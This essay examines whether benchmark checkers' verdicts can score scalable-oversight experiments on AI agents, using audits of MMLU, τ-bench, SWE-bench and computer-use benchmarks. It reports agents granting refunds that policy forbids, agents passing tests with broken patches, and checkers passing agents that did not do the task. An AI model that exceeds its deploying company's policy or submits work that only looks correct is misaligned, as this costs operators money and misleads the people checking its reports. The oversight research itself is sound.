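# Are benchmark checkers' verdicts good enough to score experiments on overseeing AI agents?

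## Sandwiching experiments and the verdicts they are scored against

People who build and use AI systems increasingly have to check work that they could not easily have done themselves. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the problem of reliably supervising a system that is better than its supervisors at the skills a task needs. Proposed methods include debates between models in front of a human judge, critiques that one model writes of another's output, and questioning the model at length. Testing any of these methods requires someone other than the supervisor who knows which of the system's outputs were right, because the supervisor is assumed not to know.

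Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way round this, which she called "sandwiching". The experimenter picks a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then looks for a method that lets the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. In one of her examples, expert engineers train a model to write short functions, and people who cannot code then try to get equally good functions out of it using their own process. In another, people fluent in only one of two languages try to match a translation model trained by fluent bilinguals.

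The less capable group, called the *overseer* from here on, must lack the answers, because an overseer who could verify the work unaided would succeed even if the method were useless. But the answers must exist somewhere, or nobody could tell whether the overseer had judged correctly or had only been persuaded. In a reply to a comment on the post, Cotra endorsed a strict version of this separation, in which no data from the experts enters training.

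### An answer key in place of experts

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a small version of Cotra's proposal, which was still untested. They describe three parties. The experts have every skill the task needs and serve only as the reference at the end. The model has most of the necessary knowledge but does not reliably apply it. The non-experts understand the task and make an honest effort but lack some of the knowledge. Their job is to get right answers out of the model and to know when they have done so.

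Bowman and colleagues scored their experiment with the labels that came with the test sets instead of using experts, a simplification they call "Labels in Place of Experts". They used two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU contains exam questions from 57 subjects, many of them specialised. QuALITY contains questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, and a five-minute limit kept participants from reading a whole story. Five hired participants worked on each benchmark, answering 100 questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant and then a separate 100 without it. They could talk to the assistant however they liked but could not retrain it.

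| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoned answers | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participant with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The assisted participants beat the best model-only result by about ten points on each benchmark, and beat their own unassisted accuracy by more. These results have several caveats, most of which Bowman and colleagues raise themselves. They dropped one participant per benchmark who had scored far above the rest without help (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY), since people that good are not really non-experts. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer would never get, though accuracy rose by only 0.7%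 on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work. The expert row comes from earlier publications, and its MMLU figure is a guess at what a committee of experts would score.

The most important caveat is that every percentage above the bottom row measures agreement with MMLU's answer key, which contains mistakes. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts re-annotate 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject, 5,700 in all, tracing questions to their original source where they could. They estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty. Most of these faults are in the question or its options, which are unclear in 2.91% of the benchmark, include several correct answers in 1.54%, and include no correct answer in 0.62%. In the other 1.42%, the key names the wrong option.

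The faults are also spread unevenly across subjects. The experts found faults in 57 of 100 virology questions, including 33 with the wrong answer key. In college chemistry, 21 questions had the wrong key, and in nine subjects the experts found no faults. Where faults are common, they can greatly change how models rank. One version of Llama 3.1 ranked 16th on all the virology questions and joint first once Gema and colleagues removed the faulty ones.

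The error rates Gema and colleagues found do not carry over directly to the 2022 result, because they come from a sample of MMLU's test questions. Bowman and colleagues used the validation questions, in a version from which MMLU's maintainers had already removed some formatting errors. If the two sets are roughly alike, one or two of the 100 assisted questions had a wrong key and six or seven had some fault, which is too few to explain away a ten-point gain. Wrong keys could matter a good deal for a narrower finding, though. On 84 MMLU questions, the participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, and 81% of those answers matched the key, which leaves about 16 counted as confident mistakes. That count would include any correct answer to a question with a wrong key.

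### Episodes and checkers

Multiple-choice questions are an easy case, since the key is one letter and an expert can look it up. Much of the work that now needs overseeing comes from *agents*, models that act through tools over many steps. An *episode* is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, including its actions, its observations and the state it leaves behind. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" for the attempt, "transcript" for the record of it, and "outcome" for the final state of the environment. In place of an answer key, an agent benchmark has a *checker*, an automatic procedure that scores each episode as pass or fail. Most checkers use one or more of four methods.

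Benchmarks usually check code by running tests. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, passes a fix only if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the others still do. A test suite that omits an edge case will let a bad fix through. Tests can also reject a correct solution. Anthropic reports from an audit of Terminal-Bench that a task might ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check only one location. A variant called fuzz testing compares the agent's code with a reference implementation on automatically generated inputs, so it catches only the errors that those inputs expose. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that returns zero for every negative number, so random negative inputs reveal nothing about it.

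When the agent's job is to change something, such as a booking or a file, the checker can compare the final state with a target state. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) defines success as ending in a state equivalent to the one produced by a reference sequence of tool calls. This method allows many routes to the same result, but it ignores everything the agent did along the way. A single target is also too narrow if several end states would satisfy the request.

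For questions with short answers, the checker matches text. A checker that requires the exact string fails an agent that uses a synonym. One that looks for the right string anywhere in the response can pass an agent that lists every possible answer or puts "not" in front of the right answer. The remaining method is to have another language model judge the response, or the whole transcript, against written criteria. A model judge works better for open-ended tasks, but its verdicts can vary from run to run, and somebody has to calibrate it against human verdicts.

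A made-up task in the style of *τ-bench* (2024) shows how a checker works. An agent serves a customer played by a second language model. The customer has two flight bookings and wants to cancel the later one. The benchmark's author has given the simulated customer an instruction that the agent never sees, and has recorded the one database change that a correct agent would make. The agent looks up both bookings, asks which one to cancel, calls the cancellation tool and reports that the booking is cancelled. After the customer ends the conversation, the checker compares the database with the one that the recorded change would have produced. They match, so the verdict is a pass. This comparison doesn't use the agent's statement that it cancelled the flight, though *τ-bench* also checks the agent's messages on tasks where the customer needs particular information.

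The simulated customer's messages vary from run to run, so it may muddle its instruction and ask the agent to cancel the earlier flight. If the agent does, the final database won't match the expected one, and the checker will fail the agent even though it did what the customer asked.

Moving from exam questions to automatically checked agent tasks also departs from Cotra's proposal. She wanted "fuzzy" tasks, where nobody can simply write down an algorithm that recognises success, and she excluded Go because its rules settle who has won. An automatic checker is such an algorithm, so either the benchmark's tasks are less fuzzy than the ones she had in mind, or the checker leaves out part of what counts as success.

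### Scoring an overseer against a checker

An experiment on overseeing agents usually runs like this. The overseer examines an episode, with or without the help under test, and accepts or rejects the agent's work without seeing the checker's verdict. Write *o* for the overseer's verdict on an episode, *y* for the checker's and *t* for the *true outcome*, meaning whether the episode did what the task asked under a stated definition of success. Over *n* episodes the experimenter reports

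$$\text{measured accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[o_i = y_i]$$

and would like to know the same sum with *t* in place of *y*. The two are certain to coincide only if the checker is right every time. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of four benchmarks for tool-using agents, measures the gap between checker and truth directly: people inspect an episode and assign their own pass or fail, and any mismatch with the benchmark's label counts as a disagreement.

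Here is the comparison laid out for 100 episodes, with invented counts.

| | Checker: pass | Checker: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer: accept** | 50 | 10 |
| **Overseer: reject** | 8 | 32 |

The overseer agrees with the checker on 82 episodes, so its measured accuracy is 82%. The experimenter would also report that the overseer accepted 10 of 42 failures (about 24%) and rejected 8 of 58 successes (about 14%).

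Each of those statements assumes that the column headings are correct. A *false pass* is an episode in the left column whose true outcome is failure, and a *false fail* is an episode in the right column whose true outcome is success. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports a false fail in WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks and one of the paper's five benchmarks. WebArena's text matching failed an agent that had correctly listed the five book recommendations the task asked for. Zhu and colleagues found false passes in *τ-bench*, where some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline doesn't allow to be changed. The correct result for these requests is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns nothing passes.

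The effect of a wrong checker verdict on the score depends on whether the overseer agrees with it. If the overseer accepts an episode that the checker wrongly failed, or rejects one that it wrongly passed, the table records a mistake that the overseer did not make. Such cases fall among the table's 18 *disputed episodes*, which are at least visible as disagreements. If the overseer instead accepts a false pass or rejects a false fail, both are wrong, but the table records a success. The four counts do not distinguish such a *joint error* from an episode that both got right.

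Sometimes the task itself is at fault. Zhu and colleagues distinguish two requirements. A positive verdict should mean that the agent succeeded, and an agent should be able to succeed if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. A *broken task*, one that nobody can complete or fairly score as it stands, fails the second requirement, and repairing the checker alone may not help.

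### The argument under test

The case against relying on checkers in these experiments has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Checkers give wrong verdicts at a material rate.
2. The wrong verdicts concentrate on hard, ambiguous or unusual episodes.
3. Those same episodes are the ones that test an overseer.
4. Therefore, results that experimenters score against checkers' verdicts mislead.

"Material" must mean large enough to matter relative to the effect under study. Bowman and colleagues were measuring a gain of about ten points, and a checker that erred once in a hundred episodes would barely change that result. In the computer-use audit, 15.3% of the fail verdicts examined were wrong, and errors at that rate could change it substantially.

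The argument depends mainly on the claim about concentration. That claim is plausible, because a checker encodes what its author foresaw, and an unusual episode is one the author did not foresee. Anthropic describes its model Claude Opus 4.5 failing a flight-booking task because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. But a plausible mechanism and a few striking cases do not show how often this happens, and a benchmark could just as well have errors scattered over its easy tasks through careless annotation. The third premise also needs evidence, since an episode can be hard for the agent but easy to judge afterwards. Even if the premises hold, the conclusion does not follow automatically, because two oversight methods that face the same episodes also face the same wrong verdicts, and some of the damage may cancel out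 when the experimenter compares them.

A practical objection to all this is that experts cannot re-verify everything. Anthropic lists human review as the gold standard for quality, but also as expensive, slow and often dependent on having experts available at scale. An agent's episode takes longer to review than a multiple-choice question, and experts do not always agree even on multiple-choice questions. In five of the most fault-ridden MMLU subjects, Gema and colleagues measured how well their annotators agreed on whether a question was faulty. Agreement ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Bowman and colleagues used a labelled test set instead of experts because it made a first experiment much simpler to run.

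## What counts as the true outcome of an agent's episode

An expert who re-verifies an episode needs to know what question to answer. "Did the agent succeed?" can mean at least four things:

- The checker's rule: the episode meets the condition that the benchmark's author coded.
- The written task: the agent did what its instructions asked, on an ordinary reading, including any policy document that came with them.
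- The requester's wish: the person who made the request got what they wanted, including what they didn't spell out.
- The professional standard: a responsible person in the relevant job would accept the work.

A checker's verdicts are correct by definition under its own rule, so they would be perfect labels for an experiment that asked overseers to predict them. Experimenters usually want overseers to judge one of the other three things. The verdict is then only a proxy, and its accuracy depends on which of the three they choose.

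### Where the four senses come apart

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, the July 2026 audit of tool-using benchmarks, describes a clear case from τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench. A customer asked an agent to cancel two flight reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. It made the cancellations and an upgrade the customer had also requested, and repeated the same total at the end.

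The final database matched the expected one, and so did all five expected tool calls. But the checker also searched the agent's final response for the string "1628" and didn't find it, so the episode failed. According to the audit, $1,628 is a total that still includes the reservations the customer was cancelling. The audit's experts, who judged whether the agent had achieved the user's objective, passed the episode. (The audit lists this as a retail task, apparently by mistake, since it is about flights.)

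The expected answer was wrong, so even a checker that recognised $1,628 in any format, rather than matching strings, would have failed the agent. An overseer who adds $402 to $306 and accepts the agent's answer therefore loses a point, while one who forgets the cancellations and rejects it gains a point because the checker is wrong too.

The audit also has an opposite case, in which an agent passed after transferring a customer to a human without making either of the two returns the customer had asked for. It passed because the expected database had no changes and the scoring criteria didn't explicitly require a return. Sierra, the company behind *τ-bench*, has released τ³-Bench, a newer version that corrects some expected actions and ambiguous tasks, many of them after outside audits.

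The requester's wish and the professional standard conflict when a customer wants something that the agent ought to refuse. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines 13 airline tasks from τ-bench in which the simulated customer pushes for an exception to the airline's policy. Some agents gave in and granted a credit, refund or upgrade that they should have refused. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal benchmark scores, but one gave in about four times as often as the other. When an agent gives in, the customer is satisfied but the airline that deployed the agent loses money. An experimenter who asks overseers whether the agent "did what was wanted" therefore has to tell them whose wishes to judge by.

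The table sets these episodes side by side, with an invented coding episode in the last row.

| Episode | Checker's rule | Written task | Requester's wish | Professional standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reports $708 for the remaining flights | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Agent transfers the customer and returns nothing | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Agent grants a refund that the policy forbids | Fail | Fail | Pass, for the customer | Fail |
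| Agent fixes a bug in code too messy for the project to accept | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, published a study of how far the professional standard differs from the tests in SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers (the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project), two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) from five AI models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The pull requests covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

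The maintainers either accepted each pull request or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written the code. The maintainers worked without the projects' usual automated checks, which don't run on old versions of the code, so METR told them instead that the patches had passed an automatic grader. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favours the AI patches. The main analysis used only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected all the others.

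Maintainers' decisions are noisy, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR then divided the models' merge rates by this figure, so a model whose patches maintainers merged 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were still on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

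The 24-point gap is not the tests' error rate, because it combines two kinds of rejection. Maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the reported problem, had bugs or broke other code. Those patches also fail the written task, so the tests' verdicts on them were false passes. Maintainers rejected others for code quality, because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. For those patches, the tests could still be right that the bug was gone. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes the METR report as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. This is good evidence that the tests passed broken patches, but it doesn't establish how often they did.

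METR also tried a looser criterion, which accepts a patch if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches reach roughly that level. The models' scores under this criterion were still around half their test scores, so maintainers rejecting nearly finished work can't explain the whole gap. But progress towards a merge includes code quality, so this criterion doesn't isolate the broken patches either.

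The study provides much less evidence on false fails. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The patches came from a pilot and a later check, not a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 19%. The maintainers also applied their own standard, which can differ from the written task. If a patch fixed the bug in ugly code but failed a badly written test, it would be a false fail on the written task, but a maintainer who wouldn't merge the patch would have no reason to count it as a false fail.

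Maintainers' decisions are awkward to use as the true outcome in an oversight experiment, because maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. They rejected about 15 of 47, all of which their own projects had once accepted, although they rated the human patches on average as 90% of the way to mergeable. METR can correct an average by dividing by 0.68, but an oversight experiment needs a label for each episode, and the division does not identify which rejections were noise. The data also cannot separate strict reviewers from weak patches. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, but one person reviewed everything for Sphinx and another reviewed everything for pytest.

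METR does not claim that the models are incapable of mergeable work, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, and better prompting might fix many of the quality problems. Instructions matter for overseers too, since the right label depends on what they are asked. If the experimenter gives them a bug report and asks whether the patch resolves it, a maintainer's refusal to merge over style is the wrong label, and the tests may well be closer to the truth. But if the overseers have to decide whether to merge the patch, the tests are far too lenient.

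### Episodes with no determinate outcome

Fixing the standard in advance doesn't settle every episode. *SABER* (2025), which re-audited τ-bench, gives the example of retail tasks in which the customer says to "pay with the credit card" but has several cards on file. The written task doesn't determine whether an agent that picks one without asking has followed the instruction, and the simulated customer has no further wishes to consult. By contrast, if an episode's log omits the final state of the database, there is still a fact about what happened, which better records would reveal.

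When experts disagree about an episode, some of them may be wrong, or they may hold different ideas of success. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell which. It uses 500 language items that four annotators had labelled with written explanations. Two months later, the same annotators judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. If the disagreement comes mostly from particular items, whoever is judging, it is reasonable to assume one shared truth that is hard to see. If it depends on particular people, or on pairs who reliably side with each other, the annotators probably have different truths in mind.

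In this data, the odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. Part of that link comes from the method, because Chew and colleagues used the same annotations to identify which items were ambiguous. Their items are far simpler than agent episodes, but the same analysis should be possible for episodes if several experts review each one, which METR's design did not include.

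The most common way to handle problem cases is to drop them. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the 50 original airline tasks. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50: nine where the expected actions conflict with the policy, eight with ambiguous instructions, and eight with database or grading errors. Removing them raised the average share of tasks that an agent passes on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the removed tasks must have averaged about 1.6%. That figure is low partly because Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that agents almost never passed. An oversight experiment on the remaining tasks would have a higher proportion of passes, and so fewer failures for the overseer to catch.

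Dropping tasks also discards episodes that have a usable outcome. Where only the answer key is wrong, as in the $708 case, an expert can correct the label and keep the episode. The selection may also remove whole kinds of decision. *ReIn* (2026), which studies how agents recover from errors in conversation, keeps 27 of the 50 airline tasks and 71 of the 115 retail tasks. It leaves out tasks whose reference answer changes nothing in the database and every task that requires a transfer to a human. That suits its purpose, but in practice overseers will often have to judge whether an agent should have refused a request or handed it to a human. Results from the filtered set don't show how well overseers would make those judgments.

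*SABER* repairs the faulty tasks instead, which preserves the benchmark's coverage. Repair helps only with future episodes, because an agent that has already attempted the ambiguous version was following different instructions and has to run again. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, keeps the original answers to roughly 95 questions on which a capable system disagreed with the answer key but the revisers could not prove the key wrong. It documents those disagreements. In an oversight experiment that uses this key, an overseer with an equally defensible reading is marked wrong.

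Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that a yes-or-no question loses information when a rater considers both answers reasonable. To avoid forcing a choice, they suggest asking raters for every answer they find reasonable, or adding a third label, "maybe", that means exactly "both".

To see how this affects a result, suppose an experiment has 100 episodes. The outcome is clear in 80, and in the other 20 the experts find both verdicts defensible but lean towards accepting. Overseers A and B each judge 72 of the 80 clear episodes correctly. Of the other 20, A marks 15 as unclear and accepts five, while B accepts all 20 without hesitation.

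| Treatment of the 20 episodes | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 72 of 80 (90%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Label them "accept", count "unclear" as wrong | 77 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Give them the label "unclear" | 87 of 100 | 72 of 100 |

Dropping the episodes hides the difference between the two overseers, and forcing a label rewards the one who didn't notice the problem. But reviewers can use the third label to avoid hard work. The instructions should reserve it for episodes where two verdicts are defensible under the stated standard, and ask for a separate response when reviewers lack evidence or time.

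The remaining option is to score overseers against the distribution of expert opinion. Let *q* be the share of experts who accept the episode and *p* the probability that the overseer gives to its being acceptable. One suitable penalty is the average squared error against a randomly chosen expert:

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

With *q* = 0.6, an overseer who is certain that the work is acceptable gets a penalty of 0.40, and one who answers 60% gets 0.24, the lowest possible. Scoring this way rewards overseers for knowing how contested an episode is. But it requires several experts per episode, and with only three, *q* can take just four values. It also treats an expert's misreading of the log as a legitimate opinion.

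Even a well-measured split can mislead if the experts had to choose one verdict. When ten experts split six to four, they may all think both verdicts are defensible, or each side may think the other is wrong. This difference mattered when Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity in online comments. The judge they selected with the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for multiple reasonable answers. Judging toxicity is more a matter of opinion than judging most agent tasks, so the effect on agent episodes could be much smaller.

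Giving unclear episodes the third label looks like the best default for most oversight experiments, with those episodes reported both separately and in the total. Dropping an episode is reasonable when its fault could only arise inside a benchmark, such as a request to change a flight whose date has already passed. But real customers with several cards do say "the credit card", and an experiment that drops those episodes cannot show whether its overseers would notice that the agent should have asked which card the customer meant.

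## How often checkers are wrong, and in which direction

Even when everyone agrees on the standard, a checker can fail work that meets it or pass work that doesn't. False fails happen when a check is stricter than the task, such as one that compares every field of a record when the request concerned only two. False passes happen when a check inspects too little, such as a test suite that never runs the code the agent broke. One checker can make both errors if it requires overly specific wording in a reply but doesn't check most of what the agent did.

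Let *A* be the set of episodes that do what the written task asks, and *C* the set that the checker passes. The probability of a wrong verdict is the probability of a false fail plus that of a false pass:

$$P(A \setminus C) + P(C \setminus A)$$

where both probabilities are over the episodes that a particular agent produces on a particular set of tasks. An over-strict check does no harm until some agent takes a route that the check's author didn't foresee. Few audits estimate this sum. Many look only at fails or only at passes and report the share of those verdicts that are wrong, so their percentages have different denominators and don't belong in one ranking.

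### Fail verdicts in computer use

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* drew its 150 episodes from public records of agents operating websites and desktop software. It shuffled the episodes within each agent for the four web benchmarks and within each application for the desktop benchmark OSWorld, and kept only those that the checker had marked as failed. Two language models then labelled all 150, using the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people independently labelled 104 of them, including every episode on which the models disagreed. The other 46 labels are based only on the models' agreement.

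| Benchmark | Fail verdicts reviewed | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

The overall rate of wrong verdicts is 15.3% (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%), which combines false fails (10.7%) and broken tasks (4.7%). The rate is 21.7% for both WebArena and AssistantBench, but for different reasons. WebArena's answer matching rejected acceptable answers. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where they encountered CAPTCHAs and search engines that didn't work. One of OSWorld's broken tasks required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

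For scoring an overseer, these two kinds of fault shouldn't count equally. If a CAPTCHA stopped the agent from finding an answer, the agent didn't do what the task asked, and an overseer who rejects the episode is right. The fail verdict is unfair to the agent as a measure of its ability, but it is still a correct label for what happened. The 10.7% is therefore closer to the rate at which these fail verdicts would mislead an oversight experiment. (A task with an out-of-date reference answer is different, since there the agent may well have succeeded.)

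The differences between benchmarks are uncertain because the samples are small. Finding no wrong verdicts in 24 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, and finding five in 23 is compatible with anything from about 10% to 42%. WorkArena's checker looks up specific records and fields in ServiceNow, a business-software platform, which plausibly leaves less room for unforeseen answers than WebArena's text matching does. But 24 episodes are too few to establish that, and according to the audit, its per-benchmark rates should not be read as calibrated estimates.

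The measured error rate also depends on who reviews the verdicts. On the 104 episodes that everyone labelled, Claude Sonnet marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, GPT-5.5 marked 13.5%, and the two human groups marked 20.2% and 13.5%. Without screenshots, one model found 8 false fails instead of 14 and the other found 6 instead of 10, so an audit that relied on text logs would have made the checkers look more accurate than they are.

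The sample contains no passes, so it provides no information about false passes. The 10.7% is the share of fail verdicts that are wrong, not the share of all verdicts. If a checker marks half of an agent's episodes as fails, about 5% of all the agent's episodes are false fails.

### Both directions in tool calling

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* covered passes as well as fails. Three experts read the complete records of 496 episodes from four benchmarks of agents that call software tools, and settled disagreements by adjudication. Their judgement differed from the benchmark's verdict on 92 episodes (18.5%).

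| Benchmark | Main checking method | Agent | Episodes | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Database comparison and checks on messages | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Model judge | MiniMax M2.7 | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Comparison of function calls and simulated state | MiniMax M2.7 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge | MiniMax M2.7 | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

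The audit reports the direction of errors only for τ²-Bench, where eight were false fails and three were false passes. The other 81 wrong verdicts could be mostly false fails or mostly false passes.

BFCL compares the state of a simulated system with a reference state after the agent has acted. In one set of 50 multi-turn tasks, the checker failed 25 episodes, 20 of them because the states didn't match. A mismatch can occur because the agent left out a required action. But the final state may also differ from the reference only in punctuation or in fields unrelated to the request, or the benchmark may have stopped the agent before it could correct an earlier mistake. The error message is the same in every case, so the log doesn't show which failures are genuine.

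Replacing fixed rules with a model judge didn't solve the problem, as the last row of the table shows. LiveMCPBench's default scorer uses one model call to write a list of criteria for the task and another to judge the episode against them. It writes a new list every time, so it can judge the same behaviour by a lenient list in one run and a strict one in the next. Over 23 complete reruns of the same 95 tasks, the benchmark score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent's behaviour also varied between those runs, so the judge can't account for the whole 19-point spread. The default judge is also a weaker model than LiveMCPBench recommends, so some of the 30.5% may be due to that choice of judge and not to the benchmark in general.

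All these rates come from an audit that states no rule for choosing its tasks and uses one agent per benchmark. A difference between two rows of the table could therefore come from the checkers, the tasks or, for τ²-Bench, the agent.

The paper also promotes its own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which creates an incentive to find fault with the established ones. In Tool-Veritas, fixed checks on the final state decide whether the agent did the task, and a model judge assesses only qualities such as communication. The paper reports that Tool-Veritas's verdicts matched expert judgement in 401 of 420 episodes, or 95.5%. It acknowledges that the comparison with the established benchmarks isn't like for like, because the tasks and most of the agents differ.

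The Tool-Veritas checker was 95.5% accurate overall, but all 19 disagreements were false fails. It issued only 74 fail verdicts, so about 26% of them were wrong, a worse rate than that of the web and desktop checkers in the computer-use audit. Overall accuracy is therefore the wrong measure for an experimenter who wants to know how well overseers catch bad work, because that experiment needs reliable fail verdicts.

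### Patches that pass and are wrong

The best evidence on false passes comes from software engineering, where researchers can run more tests on a patch that has already passed. METR's maintainers rejected many such patches, but partly for reasons of style. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) looked for functional errors in all 877 passing patches that three coding agents had produced for SWE-bench Verified.

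When SWE-bench scores a patch, it runs only the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the original bug. Wang and colleagues first ran the projects' other existing tests, ignoring failures that concerned only coding conventions. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) broke something that the reference fix did not. These false passes are hard to dispute because the projects' own developers wrote the tests.

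Next, they had a language model write tests meant to give different results on the agent's patch and the reference patch. The tests found a difference for 260 patches (29.6%). A patch can differ from the reference and still be correct, so the researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand. One author labelled them and consulted a second on doubtful cases. They judged 22 patches wrong and four right, and could not decide on the other 51.

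One of the wrong patches concerned SymPy, a mathematics library. A user had reported that creating a point with automatic evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates, even though the coordinates were integers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but the library now accepted points with imaginary coordinates. Half of the 22 wrong patches, including this one, fixed the reported problem but damaged something else. Another six fixed the problem only for some inputs.

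For most of the undecided patches, correctness depends on details that the bug report left unspecified. One agent fixed a bug in saving figures by discarding the figure's canvas (its drawing surface), while the reference fix kept the canvas available after loading. Nobody had specified whether the canvas was needed at that point.

Wang and colleagues estimate from the hand-checked sample that 11.0% of all passing patches are wrong. They applied the sample's rate of 22 wrong patches in 77 to all 260 divergent patches, which gives about 74, and added 23 that had failed the developers' tests but were not among the 260. They counted every undecided patch as acceptable. If all of those were wrong, the estimate would be about 31%. The true figure is presumably in between, and 11% is closer to a minimum than to a midpoint, especially because the generated tests will have missed some faults.

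*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested patches more aggressively and reported a higher figure. Its added tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. GPT-5 wrote these tests in two stages. The first stage added tests to run code connected to the fix that existing tests never ran. In the second, GPT-5 wrote plausible but faulty fixes that still passed, then wrote tests to reject them. The second stage also loosened any test that rejected a fix if at least two of three model judges considered that fix equivalent to the reference.

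Yu and colleagues describe all 2,184 rejected patches as semantically incorrect, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports, because a new test is itself a checker and can be stricter than the task. When they inspected all 500 tasks by hand, they found 53 with new tests tied to details of the reference patch, and they corrected those tests before computing the final figure. Leaving out the 53 tasks altogether lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%. They also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, attributing 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, but this was not a blind check of whether each patch was wrong.

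In Yu and colleagues' leading example, the task was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The reference patch converts the password to text first, but 25 agent patches did not. All 25 passed the original tests, which tried only text passwords, and failed a new test that used a non-text password. The failure is real, but the task as Yu and colleagues summarise it doesn't mention non-text passwords, so a reviewer applying the written task could reasonably accept or reject the patches.

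An earlier tool for adding tests, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, about 1%. The estimated share of false passes on this benchmark therefore ranges from 1% to nearly 20%, depending on how thoroughly researchers test the patches. The low figure is surely too low, since running the developers' existing tests caught 7.8% of the patches from three older agents. The high figure isn't settled either, and depends partly on which model writes the tests. On 50 random tasks, GPT-5's tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 19.4 percentage points, while tests from GLM-4.7, an open model, lowered them by 15.9.

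Harder tasks don't come with better tests. SWE-bench Pro is a more difficult successor to SWE-bench Verified. The best agent in the study solved 45.9% of its tasks, compared with 78.8% on Verified. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed, average scores fell by 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. This doesn't mean that 30% of verdicts are wrong, because an agent can fail a broken task through its own mistakes.

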